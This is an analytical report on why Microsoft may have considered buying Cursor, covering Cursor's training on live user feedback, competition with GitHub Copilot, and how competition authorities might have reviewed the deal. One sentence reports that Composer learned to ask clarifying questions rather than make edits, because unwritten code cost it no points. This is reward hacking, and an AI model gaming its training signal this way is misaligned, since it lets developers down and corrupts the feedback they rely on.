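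Microsoft was far from matching the leading AI laboratories. The models that Suleyman's team released that April were for transcription, voice and images, while some of the leading laboratories were building models with around 10 trillion parameters, according to researchers who spoke to Reuters. Parameters are the numbers in a model that training adjusts, and their count is a rough measure of the model's size. The *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026), by Cursor's research team, gives the size of Kimi K2.5, the Chinese model on which Composer 2 is built, as 1.04 trillion parameters, of which 32 billion are active at a time.

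Cursor's researchers had done only the later part of the work. They trained Kimi further on a large body of code, then used reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts many coding tasks and training strengthens whatever led to good results. Composer 2 scored 73.7 on SWE-bench Multilingual, a test of fixing software problems in several programming languages, and 61.7 on Terminal-Bench, a test of command-line tasks. The report calls both results comparable to those of state-of-the-art systems. The researchers would have been useful to Suleyman, but only for part of his target, since nothing in Composer involved images or audio.

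Microsoft could also find research staff for far less. Inception, the startup it was talking to in May, wanted a little over $1 billion, according to Reuters, while investors were preparing to value Cursor at about $50 billion. Researchers can be extremely expensive, but a difference that large suggests Microsoft would have been paying mostly for Cursor's product and users. Reuters' sources gave staff as a reason for the search as a whole, but that reason explains the talks with Inception better than it explains the interest in Cursor.

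### What a coding product adds to training

The maker of a coding assistant can record which suggestions developers accept and use that data to train the next version. By September 2025, Cursor's autocomplete, Tab, was handling over 400 million requests a day. *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* (Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain) uses a simplified example to explain how the company used the resulting data.

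Suppose Cursor wants Tab to show a suggestion only when the developer is at least 25 percent likely to accept it. Training gives the model 0.75 points for an accepted suggestion, subtracts 0.25 for a rejected one, and gives nothing for showing no suggestion. If *p* is the chance of acceptance, a suggestion earns on average 0.75*p* − 0.25(1 − *p*), or *p* − 0.25. The model therefore gains points on average from suggestions with a chance above 25 percent and loses points on those below it. Developers label the examples when they press Tab or carry on typing, so no separate labeling is needed.

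The version that Cursor trained this way made 21 percent fewer suggestions, and developers accepted them at a 28 percent higher rate. Developers therefore accepted about the same number of suggestions as before (0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01), with fewer interruptions.

Old records are of limited use in this method because it requires reactions to suggestions from the model that Cursor is currently training. After each update, the company has to release the new version to users and collect fresh reactions, a cycle that took it an hour and a half to two hours. A buyer that wanted this advantage would need the live product and its users, because a copy of the database, or a licence to it, would soon be out of date.

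Cursor later applied the idea to Composer, whose work is harder to judge because an agent may change many files before the developer responds. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues) reports that the company collected billions of tokens of user interactions in each cycle and could release an improved version every five hours. In a test on Composer 1.5, the agent's edits stayed in the code 2.28 percent more often and users sent 3.13 percent fewer dissatisfied replies. These gains are modest, and the training signal is easy to corrupt. At one stage Composer learned to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, because it lost no points for code it hadn't written, and Cursor had to change the scoring.

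Cursor also learned what to test from how people used its product. It built its own benchmark from its engineers' real sessions, where the median task changed 181 lines of code, compared with 7 to 10 in two widely used public benchmarks. The requests were also shorter and vaguer. A company that has only public benchmarks could easily train its model for smaller, more clearly specified tasks than the ones developers give it.

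Suleyman evidently saw the value of such data. Shortly before Microsoft's Build conference, he told Semafor that the company wanted its models to be the best at using VS Code and GitHub, and was working on this partly by "collecting trajectories of actual use". A trajectory is the sequence of steps an agent takes through a task. By then Microsoft had told employees in some divisions to switch from Claude Code to Copilot, partly to save money and partly to improve its own product through use. Suleyman wasn't talking about Cursor, so that Microsoft wanted to buy it for its data is a reasonable inference but still an inference.

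Microsoft already had a similar source of data, which weakens this motive. GitHub announced in March 2026 that from 24 April it would train on the activity of Copilot users on free and individual plans, including the suggestions they accepted or modified, unless they opted out. It had already seen acceptance rates rise after training on data from Microsoft's own employees. GitHub had also trained its own completion model, which had a 12 percent higher acceptance rate and left 20 percent more suggested text in the finished code, according to GitHub's *The road to better completions*. Microsoft was starting to collect more of this data from Copilot at about the time it was considering buying Cursor.

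GitHub did not collect this data from anyone on its Business and Enterprise plans, however, and Copilot was strongest in large companies. Cursor's data could have been most valuable in filling that gap, since large companies provided most of Cursor's revenue. But corporate customers tend to be protective of their code, and Cursor does not say in either post whether it trained on their work. If it did not, Microsoft would have bought more of the kind of data it was already getting from individual developers.

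### Copilot's customers and the threat to GitHub

Microsoft had regarded Cursor as a serious competitor for some time. Newcomer, citing a person briefed on the situation, reported that Nadella had made beating Cursor a top priority and was putting enormous pressure on the GitHub team. Microsoft also reorganised GitHub to compete with Cursor and Anthropic, according to ITPro's *Microsoft is shaking up GitHub in preparation for a battle*, which relies on Business Insider.

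By spring 2026 the concern extended beyond Copilot. Holmes's *Microsoft Executives Sound the Alarm Over GitHub’s Eroding AI Lead* reports that Jay Parikh, who oversees the division that includes GitHub, had privately warned colleagues of a critical threat to the unit. GitHub had suffered major outages, and Microsoft had apologised to customers. According to a passage quoted in Parekh's newsletter, *AI*, Parikh named Cursor and Claude Code as rivals that could displace more than Copilot. Cursor had bought Graphite, which moved it closer to GitHub's older business of storing code and managing changes to it. The title of Drew's *Cursor Sees Opening as GitHub Flounders* indicates that Cursor saw GitHub's troubles as an opportunity.

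So Microsoft had a strong defensive reason to buy Cursor. Buying it would have removed a competitor that was starting to threaten GitHub, and stopped other large technology companies from acquiring Cursor. This best explains why Microsoft would want Cursor in particular, though nobody has reported it as a motive. But Claude Code would have remained a rival, and by February it was already earning more than Cursor.

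Buying Cursor would have given Microsoft a product that many developers liked better than Copilot. Microsoft's problem was that developers knew about Copilot but preferred something else. JetBrains (2026) found that 79 percent of developers had heard of Copilot by the summer, far more than used it at work. The purchase would also have brought Microsoft many active users, but probably few new corporate relationships, because Cursor's customers included most of the largest American companies, which presumably bought something from Microsoft already.

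Much of what came with those users would have duplicated Microsoft's own products. Microsoft already had an autocomplete model, a coding agent and the editor from which Cursor made its own. Keeping both Cursor and Copilot would have meant paying two teams to do similar work. Merging them would have saved money, but some of Cursor's users had picked it over Copilot and might have left for Claude Code. Copilot also worked in editors that Cursor couldn't easily replace, including JetBrains' programs, where 39 percent of Copilot's users had it.

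### Would Cursor have made Microsoft less dependent?

If Microsoft mainly wanted independence from OpenAI, Cursor was an odd choice, because it was mostly a product company and bought its most capable models from Anthropic and OpenAI. Microsoft would have acquired another large customer of the labs it wanted to rely on less.

None of Microsoft's options would have solved this problem. Leaving Cursor's users free to choose their models would have increased Microsoft's payments to Anthropic, which were already growing elsewhere. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, summarises a report in The Information that Microsoft was on track by October to pay Anthropic more than $2 billion a year for models in its Copilot assistant for Office, a separate product from GitHub Copilot. Charles Lamanna, the executive who had argued for using Anthropic, thought it dangerous to build around a single supplier for too long.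 Buying from two suppliers reduces the risk of depending on either one, but Microsoft could do that without buying Cursor.

Microsoft could have made Cursor much more profitable by moving its users to OpenAI's models, if Microsoft's licence for those models covered products it acquired. The published summaries don't address whether it did. Microsoft can run the models at no extra cost under the licence, whereas Cursor had to pay OpenAI's prices and was barely making a gross profit. This may have mattered more than the other arguments for the deal if Microsoft worked out the numbers. But the move would have tied Cursor more closely to OpenAI, the opposite of what Reuters' sources said Microsoft wanted.

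Composer, Cursor's own model, offered Microsoft the most independence. But Microsoft could have started from an open model like Kimi without buying a company, and a product built on an open model needs a new base model whenever the old one falls behind. An open model would not have given Microsoft Cursor's training method, the staff who developed it or the daily feedback from Cursor's users.

Those would have been worth more to a company that already had a good general model. Cursor could have adapted such a model for coding, given it to many developers and used their reactions to improve it. Suleyman's team hoped to have that model by 2027, and Cursor's researchers might have helped build it. According to Windows Central, the researchers said in April that a shortage of computing power had held back their own training. Microsoft had far more computing power than Cursor, though it also had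 to supply OpenAI, its cloud customers and Suleyman's team.

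## On what grounds could a competition authority have objected?

Microsoft never asked an authority to approve a purchase of Cursor, so how a review would have gone can only be judged by applying the merger law of spring 2026 to what was public about the two companies. The most obvious objection, and probably the strongest, was that Copilot and Cursor competed with each other. An authority could also have raised an objection about VS Code and GitHub, which Microsoft owned and many other coding tools relied on.

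In the United States, section 7 of the Clayton Act bans any acquisition whose effect "may be substantially to lessen competition, or to tend to create a monopoly". Because of the word "may", the government has to show a real risk of harm but does not have to predict exactly what the merged company would do. The U.S. Department of Justice and Federal Trade Commission's *Merger Guidelines* (2023) describe how the agencies look for that risk. An agency needs a court order to stop a merger before it closes, and judges do not have to follow the guidelines.

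Companies still plan around the agencies' approach. The law firm Covington's *Considering Judicial Treatment of the 2023 Merger Guidelines* (2025) recalls that critics of the guidelines worried not only about lawsuits but also that a tough approach to review could deter deals. If Reuters' sources are right, the prospect of such a review deterred Microsoft from buying Cursor.

American merger trials usually follow three steps from a 1990 appeal decision, *United States v. Baker Hughes*. The government first shows that the merger looks harmful, and market shares alone can be enough. The companies then bring evidence that the shares are misleading. If they succeed, the government has to prove the harm with further evidence.

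### Who could have reviewed the deal

American law requires companies to notify the Federal Trade Commission and the Justice Department of any large acquisition and wait before completing it. DLA Piper's *FTC announces 2026 HSR thresholds* puts the minimum deal value for 2026 at $133.9 million. The size of the two companies also matters for deals up to $535.5 million, but not above that. Investors were preparing to value Cursor at about $50 billion, far above both thresholds. At that price, Microsoft would have paid the top filing fee of $2.46 million, which Lowenstein Sandler's *Federal Trade Commission Announces 2026 HSR Thresholds and Filing Fees* lists for deals of $5.869 billion or more.

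The wait is 30 days in most cases, according to Honigman's *New 2026 HSR Thresholds to Take Effect Mid-February*. If the agency still has doubts, it can issue a "second request" for internal documents and data, and the companies cannot close the deal until they have largely complied and waited again. This can add many months. In July 2026 the Justice Department introduced a narrower version, which lawyers quoted in Law360's *Assessing DOJ Antitrust's New, Faster Merger Review Option* took as a sign of a friendlier attitude to business, but by then SpaceX had agreed to buy Cursor.

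The European Union's main test for reviewing a merger requires the two companies to have combined worldwide turnover of more than €5 billion, and each to have more than €250 million in the EU. Microsoft easily exceeds both figures, but Cursor's actual revenue in 2025 was roughly $600 million, so it would have needed to make nearly half of its sales in the EU. Cursor might have met a secondary test, which requires only €100 million of EU sales from each company, along with minimum sales in at least three member states.

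GitHub was also too small for the main test when Microsoft bought it in 2018. According to the European Commission's *Case M.8994* (2018), Austria, Cyprus, Germany and the United Kingdom could each have reviewed the deal under national law, but Microsoft asked the Commission to review it instead, and none of the four objected. Microsoft could have made the same request for Cursor if at least three member states had been able to review the purchase. Germany and Austria can review a deal based on its price when the target has low turnover but significant local business, so at $50 billion those two countries could have counted towards the three. The United Kingdom no longer counts, because it has left the EU and reviews mergers separately.

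The British rules are broader. The CMA can examine a purchase if the target's UK turnover exceeds £100 million, the threshold since January 2025, or if the two companies together supply more than 25 percent of some product in the country. Cursor would have met the first condition only if more than a fifth of its 2025 sales were British. It could more easily have met the second, since Copilot and Cursor had a large share of AI coding tools by most measures and the CMA has wide discretion over which measure to use. A newer test, which doesn't require any overlap between the companies, covers a buyer with a third of some UK market and more than £350 million in UK turnover if the target has a connection to the country.

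It is less clear whether the CMA would have wanted to take the case. The law firm Weil reports that the British government proposed in March 2025 to make the merger regime faster and more predictable, after the CMA had opened five inquiries into AI partnerships and found in four that it had no power to act. The main question in those inquiries was whether a large company had gained enough influence over a smaller one to count as a merger. An outright purchase of Cursor would clearly have counted as one.

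### Measuring concentration

American agencies often begin with market concentration, which they measure with the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, or HHI. They square the percentage share of every firm in the market and add up the results, as the Congressional Research Service (2024) explains. A monopoly scores 100², or 10,000, and a market split equally among ten firms scores 1,000. When firms with shares *a* and *b* merge, (*a* + *b*)², which equals *a*² + 2*ab* + *b*², replaces *a*² + *b*² in the total, so the HHI rises by 2*ab*.

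Under the 2023 guidelines, as set out in Paul Weiss' *DOJ and FTC Issue Final 2023 Merger Guidelines*, the agencies presume a merger illegal if it raises the HHI by more than 100 and either leaves it above 1,800 or creates a firm with more than 30 percent of the market. A merger between two firms with a little over 7 percent each raises the HHI by that much. The previous guidelines, from 2010, set the thresholds at an HHI of 2,500 and a rise of 200.

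These numbers appear to have still applied in spring 2026. Andrew Ferguson, whom President Trump made chairman of the FTC, announced in February 2025 that the agency would keep the guidelines written under the previous administration as the framework for its reviews. According to the FTC, he argued that constant rewriting damages an agency's credibility. Neither agency appears to have replaced the guidelines since.

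The 30 percent figure comes from a 1963 Supreme Court decision about a merger of two Philadelphia banks. That merger would have raised the HHI by roughly 600, so a judge might give the presumption less weight where the rise is only slightly above 100.

The presumptions would apply differently to Microsoft and Cursor depending on which products belong in the market. Microsoft and Cursor are the merging firms in each of the three invented markets below.

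| | Narrow market | Wide market, no clear leader | Wide market, one large leader |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shares before the merger (%) | 25, 20, 20, 15, 10, 10 | 20, 15, 12, 10, 10, 10, 8, 8, 7 | 40, 12, 10, 10, 10, 10, 8 |
| Shares of the merging firms | 25 and 20 | 12 and 10 | 12 and 10 |
| Combined share | 45% | 22% | 22% |
| HHI before | 1,850 | 1,246 | 2,208 |
| Rise (2*ab*) | 1,000 | 240 | 240 |
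| HHI after | 2,850 | 1,486 | 2,448 |
| Presumed illegal? | Yes, on both grounds | No | Yes, on HHI |

In the narrow market the merger fails both tests by a wide margin. Across the wide markets the two firms' shares and the rise in the HHI are the same, but the agencies would presume the merger illegal only where another company is far ahead. Claude Code's rapid growth could therefore have made the presumption easier to trigger, because a large leader raises the HHI, even though Microsoft would naturally have cited Anthropic's success as proof of strong competition.

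No published figures are good enough to replace the invented ones, because Copilot's revenue is missing and JetBrains' percentages are not market shares. The percentages do allow a rough check if each developer's use of a tool counts as one unit of the market. In January 2026 the figures were 29 percent for Copilot and 18 percent for Cursor, or 47 points together. Those 47 points would be 30 percent of the market or less only if the percentages for all tools added up to at least 157. Copilot, Cursor, Claude Code and Codex together had only 68, so the other tools would have needed another 89 points, which seems unlikely.

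By the summer, Copilot and Cursor together had fallen to 33 points and Claude Code had risen to 39, so the same method gives a closer result. The combined share would fall below 30 percent if all tools totaled more than 110 points, and Copilot, Cursor, Claude Code, Codex and JetBrains' own products already totaled 97. Even then, Claude Code's size would keep the HHI above 1,800 until the total reached about 128. Based on the only large surveys from the period, the agencies could probably have presumed the merger illegal both before and after Microsoft's decision, although the margin was wider in January.

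A user count is a crude substitute for sales, but authorities do use such figures. The European Commission relied on user surveys in the GitHub case, and its decision also shows how little a high share can matter. It put GitHub's worldwide share of code hosting at 40 to 50 percent and Microsoft's at 5 to 10 percent. Those ranges imply a rise in HHI of 400 to 1,000, several times the rise that today's American presumption requires. The Commission cleared the deal without conditions, mainly because developers didn't regard Microsoft's hosting service as an alternative to GitHub's.

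### Which products competed with Cursor

Authorities often test a proposed market by imagining that one company owned every product in it. If that company could profitably raise prices by a small amount, usually 5 percent, the market is wide enough. If too many customers would leave, the authority adds the products they would leave for and repeats the test. Cursor's basic plan cost $20 a month, so the authority would ask whether too many developers who used an assistant inside an editor would switch to something else over an extra dollar a month.

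Many developers were already switching tools for reasons other than price. Claude Code, which began in the terminal, took users from both Copilot and Cursor within a year. After that, a market definition limited to assistants inside editors would have been hard to defend in court, and Microsoft would have had good evidence for including Anthropic and OpenAI in the market. An authority could still have argued for a narrower market on other grounds.

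A competition authority could have looked only at large companies. A supplier that negotiates with each corporate customer can charge some of them more than others, so the options open to a student or a small startup don't protect a bank with 10,000 developers. Copilot was strongest in large companies, and by Sacra's estimate they also provided most of Cursor's revenue. Large companies need a security review, new contracts and training to switch products. No published survey gives both products' shares of spending in this group, but a second request would have produced them.

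An authority could also have objected that Copilot and Cursor were two of the largest coding tools that let developers choose among models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Claude Code and Codex came from companies that wanted to sell their own models. A customer that didn't want to depend on one laboratory therefore had fewer tools to choose from, and the merger would have reduced that choice further. But a customer can get much the same protection by subscribing to both Claude Code and Codex, which weakens the argument.

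Finally, Cursor was a code editor, and Microsoft owned the most popular one, VS Code. In 2018 the European Commission considered possible markets for code editors, integrated development environments (editors with built-in tools for testing and running programs), and both together. Customers said they could substitute one for the other, but the Commission left the definition open because it would have cleared the purchase under any of them. Microsoft's user share for editors and development environments together was then 20 to 30 percent. By 2025 about three-quarters of the developers who answered Stack Overflow's annual survey used VS Code. That figure measures usage, not market share, but it suggests a much stronger position than in 2018. If Microsoft had half of an editor market and Cursor only 2 percent, the merger would raise the HHI by 200.

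The U.S. Department of Justice and Federal Trade Commission do not need to define a market precisely to see that two companies compete closely. According to their overview of the guidelines, they can also object when a merger eliminates substantial competition between the two firms, whatever the firms' combined market share. Evidence of that competition usually comes from customers and the companies' own documents.

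Microsoft competed more directly with Cursor than it had with GitHub. In 2018 almost all the GitHub users who answered the Commission named GitLab and Bitbucket as the alternatives they would consider, and the Commission found that Microsoft sold to older corporate developers while GitHub attracted younger ones working with open-source tools. In 2026 Copilot and Cursor were selling similar subscriptions to the same developers and the same large companies. Microsoft's executives reportedly saw Cursor as a serious threat. If their emails confirmed this, Microsoft's lawyers would have struggled to argue that the two products hardly competed. The executives would presumably have mentioned Claude Code just as often in those emails, which would have helped Microsoft.

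### Would Codex have counted as Microsoft's?

Microsoft owned about 27 percent of OpenAI, which made Codex. If an authority treated Codex as Microsoft's product, the merger would look considerably worse. If Codex is the firm with 15 percent of the invented narrow market, counting it as Microsoft's raises Microsoft's share before the merger from 25 to 40 percent. Buying Cursor's 20 percent would then raise the HHI by 1,600 instead of 1,000.

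The CMA had invited comments on Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI in December 2023, weeks after OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman as chief executive and then reinstated him with Microsoft's support. *Microsoft Corporation’s partnership with OpenAI, Inc* (2025), the CMA's decision of 5 March, concluded that Microsoft had a high level of "material influence" over OpenAI but did not control it. British law recognises three levels of control, from lowest to highest: material influence, which is the ability to affect a company's policy; de facto control, which is the ability to determine it; and a controlling interest.

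Microsoft's influence over OpenAI came from its investment of more than $13 billion, its supply of computing power and its rights to OpenAI's technology. But Microsoft could not appoint anyone to OpenAI's board, and OpenAI had found other investors and made a deal with Apple. The CMA gave particular weight to a change in January 2025, when Microsoft loosened the terms that made it OpenAI's only supplier of computing power. The CMA believed Microsoft had gained its influence in 2019, too long ago for a review, so only a later move to full control could have given the CMA jurisdiction.

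The CMA therefore never decided whether the partnership harmed competition. Joel Bamford, its executive director for mergers, wrote that nobody should read the finding as "a clean bill of health", according to the BBC's *UK competition watchdog drops Microsoft-OpenAI probe*. The decision came two months before OpenAI launched Codex and does not discuss coding tools.

OpenAI became more independent after that. The amendments of October 2025 and April 2026 let it work with other cloud companies, and its products competed with Microsoft's for the same customers. An authority would probably have treated Codex as a separate competitor in spring 2026, but it could still have questioned how well Codex protected customers, because Microsoft owned part of OpenAI. Suppose that Copilot and Codex each earn a profit of $10 a month on a customer. Microsoft loses $10 a month when a Copilot user moves to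 Claude Code. It loses only $7.30 when the user moves to Codex, because its stake in OpenAI entitles it to $2.70 of the profit there. Microsoft also received a share of OpenAI's revenue, which would reduce the loss further. Under the American guidelines, officials should consider partial ownership of this kind.

OpenAI's position was odder still because it had invested in Cursor. After the merger, Microsoft would have owned outright two of the four tools that led JetBrains' surveys, Copilot and Cursor, and part of the company behind a third, Codex. The fourth was Anthropic's Claude Code. Microsoft had invested in Anthropic too, committing up to $5 billion in November 2025, but that bought only a small minority holding in a company then worth hundreds of billions of dollars.

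### VS Code and GitHub as inputs

Foreclosure occurs when a merged firm harms rivals by withholding or degrading something they need. The European Commission asks whether the merged firm could do this, whether it would gain from it, and whether competition would suffer as a result. American agencies ask much the same questions. They set no share above which they presume a merger of this kind illegal, but Crowell's *DOJ and FTC Issue Final 2023 Merger Guidelines With Significant Changes* notes that they infer actual or approaching monopoly power from a share of 50 percent or more.

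Microsoft controlled several things that makers of coding tools needed. Cursor and some of its competitors had built their editors from VS Code's open-source code. Other companies sold assistants as VS Code extensions and distributed them through Microsoft's marketplace. Coding agents read projects on GitHub and submitted their changes there.

In a 2025 dispute, Microsoft showed that it was willing to use some of this control. Anyone may copy VS Code's source code, but Microsoft keeps some of its own extensions under a more restrictive licence, and its terms reserve the marketplace for Microsoft's products. In April 2025, after an update, Microsoft's extension for the programming languages C and C++ stopped working in Cursor and other modified copies of VS Code. The licence had long ruled out such use, but Microsoft began enforcing that term in the same month that it released Copilot's agent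 mode to all VS Code users, when Cursor was becoming a serious competitor. Cursor's developers said they would move to open-source replacements.

An authority could have cited the episode as evidence that Microsoft could and would hinder a rival editor. Microsoft could have replied that it made little difference, because Cursor found substitutes and its annualised revenue had reached $500 million by June. Cursor and other copies of VS Code could also get most extensions from Open VSX, an independent marketplace run by the Eclipse Foundation.

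An authority would also have had to show that buying Cursor gave Microsoft more ability or more reason to hurt rivals. Microsoft already owned VS Code and GitHub, and it already had a reason to favour Copilot. Buying Cursor would have ended any reason to exclude Cursor itself, but it could have increased what Microsoft gained by hurting other rivals. Suppose Microsoft makes VS Code work badly with a rival's extension, and 100 of the rival's users leave. If 20 of them choose Copilot and 15 choose Cursor, Microsoft gains 20 customers before the merger and 35 after it. The damage to VS Code's reputation might be worth 35 customers but not 20. These numbers are invented too, and an authority would have needed real ones from surveys or internal data.

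The European Commission rejected similar concerns about GitHub. Competitors had suggested that Microsoft might connect GitHub more closely to its own tools and make it work less well with rival ones. The Commission found that this would defeat the purpose of the purchase, which was to win the trust of open-source developers, and found no sign of such a plan in Microsoft's internal documents. Customers said they would move to GitLab or Bitbucket if Microsoft tried it. Moving was fairly easy, since every developer on a project already had a copy of the code and its history. Microsoft also could not cut off one competitor's access to GitHub's programming interfaces without cutting off everyone's.

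The Commission noted that Microsoft and GitHub together had 30 to 40 percent of code editor users if the market covered editors alone. It was satisfied because developers had many other editors to choose from, and because GitHub's editor, Atom, was open source, so anyone could copy the code and continue developing it if Microsoft stopped supporting it. GitHub shut Atom down in December 2022 and volunteers continued it under another name, but by then most developers had chosen VS Code, and Atom was no longer an important competitor.

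Cursor is the best evidence for the Commission's reasoning, because it grew from a copy of Microsoft's open-source editor into a business worth tens of billions of dollars. But a later authority could have used the same history to object, arguing that the companies most likely to build the next Cursor would also start from VS Code, and that Microsoft would have bought the one that had succeeded.

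In its 2018 decision, the Commission also considered whether Microsoft might keep GitHub's data to itself, including "issues", in which users report problems, and "pull requests", in which developers propose changes. It concluded that this data was not an important input for competitors, and Microsoft said it had no concrete plans to use it. That conclusion looks weaker now, because records of a reported problem and the change that fixed it have become valuable for training and testing coding agents. But public records remain open to everyone, and most of Microsoft's advantage from private ones came from owning GitHub. An authority could have objected only to what buying Cursor would have added, a second large source of data on how developers respond to AI suggestions.

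Microsoft could also have answered these concerns by promising to open its extensions and marketplace to rival editors for ten years, or to give every agent the same access to GitHub. Authorities prefer that a company sell part of its business rather than make promises they have to police, but they sometimes accept such promises.

### The case for clearing the deal

Microsoft would have had a serious defence against the main objection. Its rivals included Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, which had the money and the models to keep competing whatever happened to Cursor. Claude Code and Codex had each gone from launch to a large following in less than eighteen months, so a judge would have had less reason than in many industries to doubt that new competitors would arrive soon enough to keep prices down.

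Customers could also switch easily. Individual developers paid by the month and often had several tools installed, and their code stayed in ordinary files that any assistant could read. A merged company that raised Copilot's price or neglected Cursor would have risked losing these customers quickly. This argument is less persuasive for large companies. Using two tools also doesn't always mean that one can replace the other, since a developer might use Copilot to complete lines and Claude Code to carry out whole tasks.

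Shares in such a market go out of date quickly. According to Weil, the CMA recognised this when it cleared Microsoft's hiring of Inflection's staff in 2024, and gave more weight to Inflection's record of innovation and to what other companies thought of it. The Supreme Court accepted a similar argument in *United States v. General Dynamics* (1974), where a coal company's past sales overstated its ability to compete because it had already committed most of its reserves. Microsoft could have made the same argument about Cursor, which relied on competitors for its strongest models, made little or nothing on each sale and was losing ground to Claude Code.

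This last argument would have been awkward for Microsoft, which would have had to tell a court that Cursor was too weak to matter while offering about $50 billion for it. Cursor was also still growing quickly, and Composer was making it less dependent on its suppliers. If an authority had looked at innovation instead of market shares, as the CMA did with Inflection, Cursor would have looked like a much stronger competitor than Inflection. Cursor had released an agent-based editor and two versions of its own model in six months. Nadella later said Microsoft had matched Cursor's agent mode, which suggests that competition from Cursor had improved Copilot.

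Microsoft could also have argued that the merger would bring benefits. It had the computing power that Cursor lacked, and its licence to OpenAI's models might have made Cursor cheaper to run. Authorities accept such benefits only if customers would share in them and the companies couldn't achieve them without merging. Cursor could rent computing power from Microsoft or anyone else, so the argument about computing power looks weak. European officials were preparing to give such benefits more weight, according to Law360's *EU Merger Overhaul Gives New Weight To Deal Efficiencies*, but their new guidelines were still a draft.

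On the public evidence, an American agency had ample reason to issue a second request and a fair chance of establishing a presumption in court that the deal would harm competition. It was much less certain to win, because the growth of Claude Code and Codex could rebut a presumption based on market shares. A settlement would also have been difficult, because the usual remedy is to sell one of the competing products. Selling Copilot would have meant separating it from GitHub and VS Code, and selling Cursor would have defeated the purpose of the acquisition.

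## What did the Inflection case show about Microsoft's AI deals?

In March 2024, Microsoft took over most of Inflection, an AI startup that made a chatbot called Pi, without buying the company. It hired nearly all of Inflection's staff and licensed its technology. The British, German and Brazilian authorities and the European Commission all decided that this amounted to an acquisition, but none of them stopped it. The British authority, the CMA, cleared it because Inflection was a weak competitor. Cursor was a much stronger one, so the decision would have given Microsoft little reassurance about buying it in 2026.

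Reuters' article on Cursor doesn't mention Inflection, and no source reports that the case influenced Microsoft's decision. The comparison is still useful because both cases involve Microsoft and the CMA published its reasoning on Inflection at length. It also raises the question of why Microsoft didn't simply hire Cursor's staff.

### The March 2024 deal

Mustafa Suleyman, Karén Simonyan and the investor Reid Hoffman founded Inflection in 2022. According to Fortune, it raised $1.3 billion in 2023 and was worth $4 billion. On 19 March 2024 Microsoft announced that Suleyman would run its consumer AI work. It called the change an "organizational update" and mentioned only "several members" of the startup's team besides Suleyman and Simonyan. The CMA's decision on the case, *Microsoft Corporation's hiring of certain former employees of Inflection* (2024), found that almost the whole team had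 moved to Microsoft.

Microsoft and Inflection also signed several agreements. Microsoft received a non-exclusive licence to Inflection's technology, which Inflection still owned and could license to others. In return for a payment, Inflection and its shareholders gave up any right to sue Microsoft over the hiring. Microsoft also increased its existing line of credit to Inflection and promised that some of the people it had hired would help the startup for a time.

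Microsoft agreed to pay around $650 million, according to the Benton Institute's *FTC Opens Antitrust Probe of Microsoft AI Deal*, which summarises a Wall Street Journal report. That was about a sixth of Inflection's valuation. Hoffman, who also sat on Microsoft's board, wrote that all of Inflection's investors would have "a good outcome".

Observers immediately suspected that Microsoft had chosen this structure to avoid a merger review. Fortune's reporter couldn't imagine Microsoft buying Inflection without a challenge from regulators. Microsoft gave the CMA a different reason, though the two explanations could both be true. It said that buying the company would have brought no material benefit, because it already had its own consumer chatbot, also called Copilot, and didn't want a second one or Pi's users.

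Microsoft could have reasoned the same way about Cursor, which duplicated much of GitHub Copilot. But the people who spoke to CNBC and Reuters described a possible purchase of the company. If they were right, Microsoft presumably saw value in Cursor's product or users that it hadn't seen in Pi.

### Why the CMA treated the hiring as a merger

British merger law applies when two "enterprises" come under common ownership or control. An enterprise is all or part of a business's activities. A buyer that acquires only "bare assets", such as equipment or individual workers, has not acquired an enterprise. In a 2015 case about the ferry operator SeaFrance, the UK Supreme Court explained that an authority has to ask whether the buyer got more than it could have by buying equipment and hiring people separately in the market.

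Microsoft argued that it had acquired only bare assets. It said that the Inflection employees it hired had each decided to resign and accept a job, and that no offer depended on how many colleagues accepted. Others had stayed or gone elsewhere. Microsoft said it needed the licence only so that its new staff could use what they knew without risking a lawsuit. Inflection still owned Pi and could develop or sell it as it liked.

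The CMA rejected this argument mainly because Microsoft had gained a team with established projects, shared knowledge and ways of working, which could start on Copilot immediately. Microsoft couldn't have got that by recruiting the same number of engineers from different companies. The CMA also regarded the developers as the core of the business, because AI models and chatbots soon become obsolete unless people who understand them keep improving them. It concluded that the team and its know-how were enough to count as an enterprise, even without the licence.

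The CMA also doubted that the employees' individual choices mattered much. Inflection had to sign the waiver before Microsoft made any job offers, so the two companies had arranged the move together. Afterwards, Inflection needed help from its former employees to support its new staff, which suggested that much of its know-how had gone to Microsoft.

Sullivan & Cromwell's *UK Merger Control* (2024) describes this as the first published decision by a competition authority on such a deal. Weil considers it a significant expansion of the CMA's practice and expected the CMA to keep reviewing similar deals, because the reforms under discussion in 2025 concerned other parts of the merger rules.

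The CMA still had to show that the deal was large enough to review. Inflection's UK turnover was too low, so the CMA relied on the alternative test, a combined share of at least 25 percent. It measured share by UK visits to the websites of 14 chatbots in February 2024. ChatGPT had 60 to 70 percent of the visits, while Microsoft's Copilot and Inflection's Pi each had 5 percent or less. The CMA counted ChatGPT as Microsoft's because Microsoft's 2019 investment had given it material influence over OpenAI. Without ChatGPT, the combined share would have been at most 10 percent, too low to meet the test on this measure.

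Microsoft objected that the figures left out mobile apps and chatbots built into other programs. The CMA accepted that the figures were imperfect but considered them good enough to establish its right to review the deal.

This precedent makes it more likely that, in a review of Cursor, the CMA would at least have considered counting Codex as Microsoft's.

### Why Inflection's weakness mattered

In the first phase of a review, the CMA asks only whether there is a realistic prospect that a merger will substantially reduce competition. If there is, the deal can go to an in-depth investigation. The Inflection deal didn't meet this fairly low standard for further investigation.

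The CMA first considered whether consumers would lose an important competing chatbot. Pi ranked tenth of the 14 chatbots, far behind the ninth, and its share of visits was flat while many competitors grew. Its underlying model was comparable to many others on standard tests of accuracy. Inflection had designed Pi to be emotionally intelligent and believed it led the market in this respect. But most of the competitors the CMA asked knew little about Inflection, and several weren't concentrating on emotional intelligence or saw it as one feature among many. Few of Microsoft's internal documents mentioned Inflection, and the CMA found no sign that Microsoft was responding to Inflection's plans. The CMA concluded that other companies could readily copy Pi's features if users came to value them.

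The second concern was competition in foundation models. Inflection was starting a business that would adapt its models for corporate customers, using much of the technology behind Pi. The potential customers who spoke to the CMA didn't think Inflection's models offered anything they couldn't get from a more established supplier, so the CMA found no realistic prospect of harm either.

The same kinds of evidence would have looked very different for Cursor.

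| What the CMA considered | Inflection in early 2024 | Cursor in early 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Position in the market | Tenth of 14 chatbots by UK web visits | Tied for second in use at work in JetBrains' January survey |
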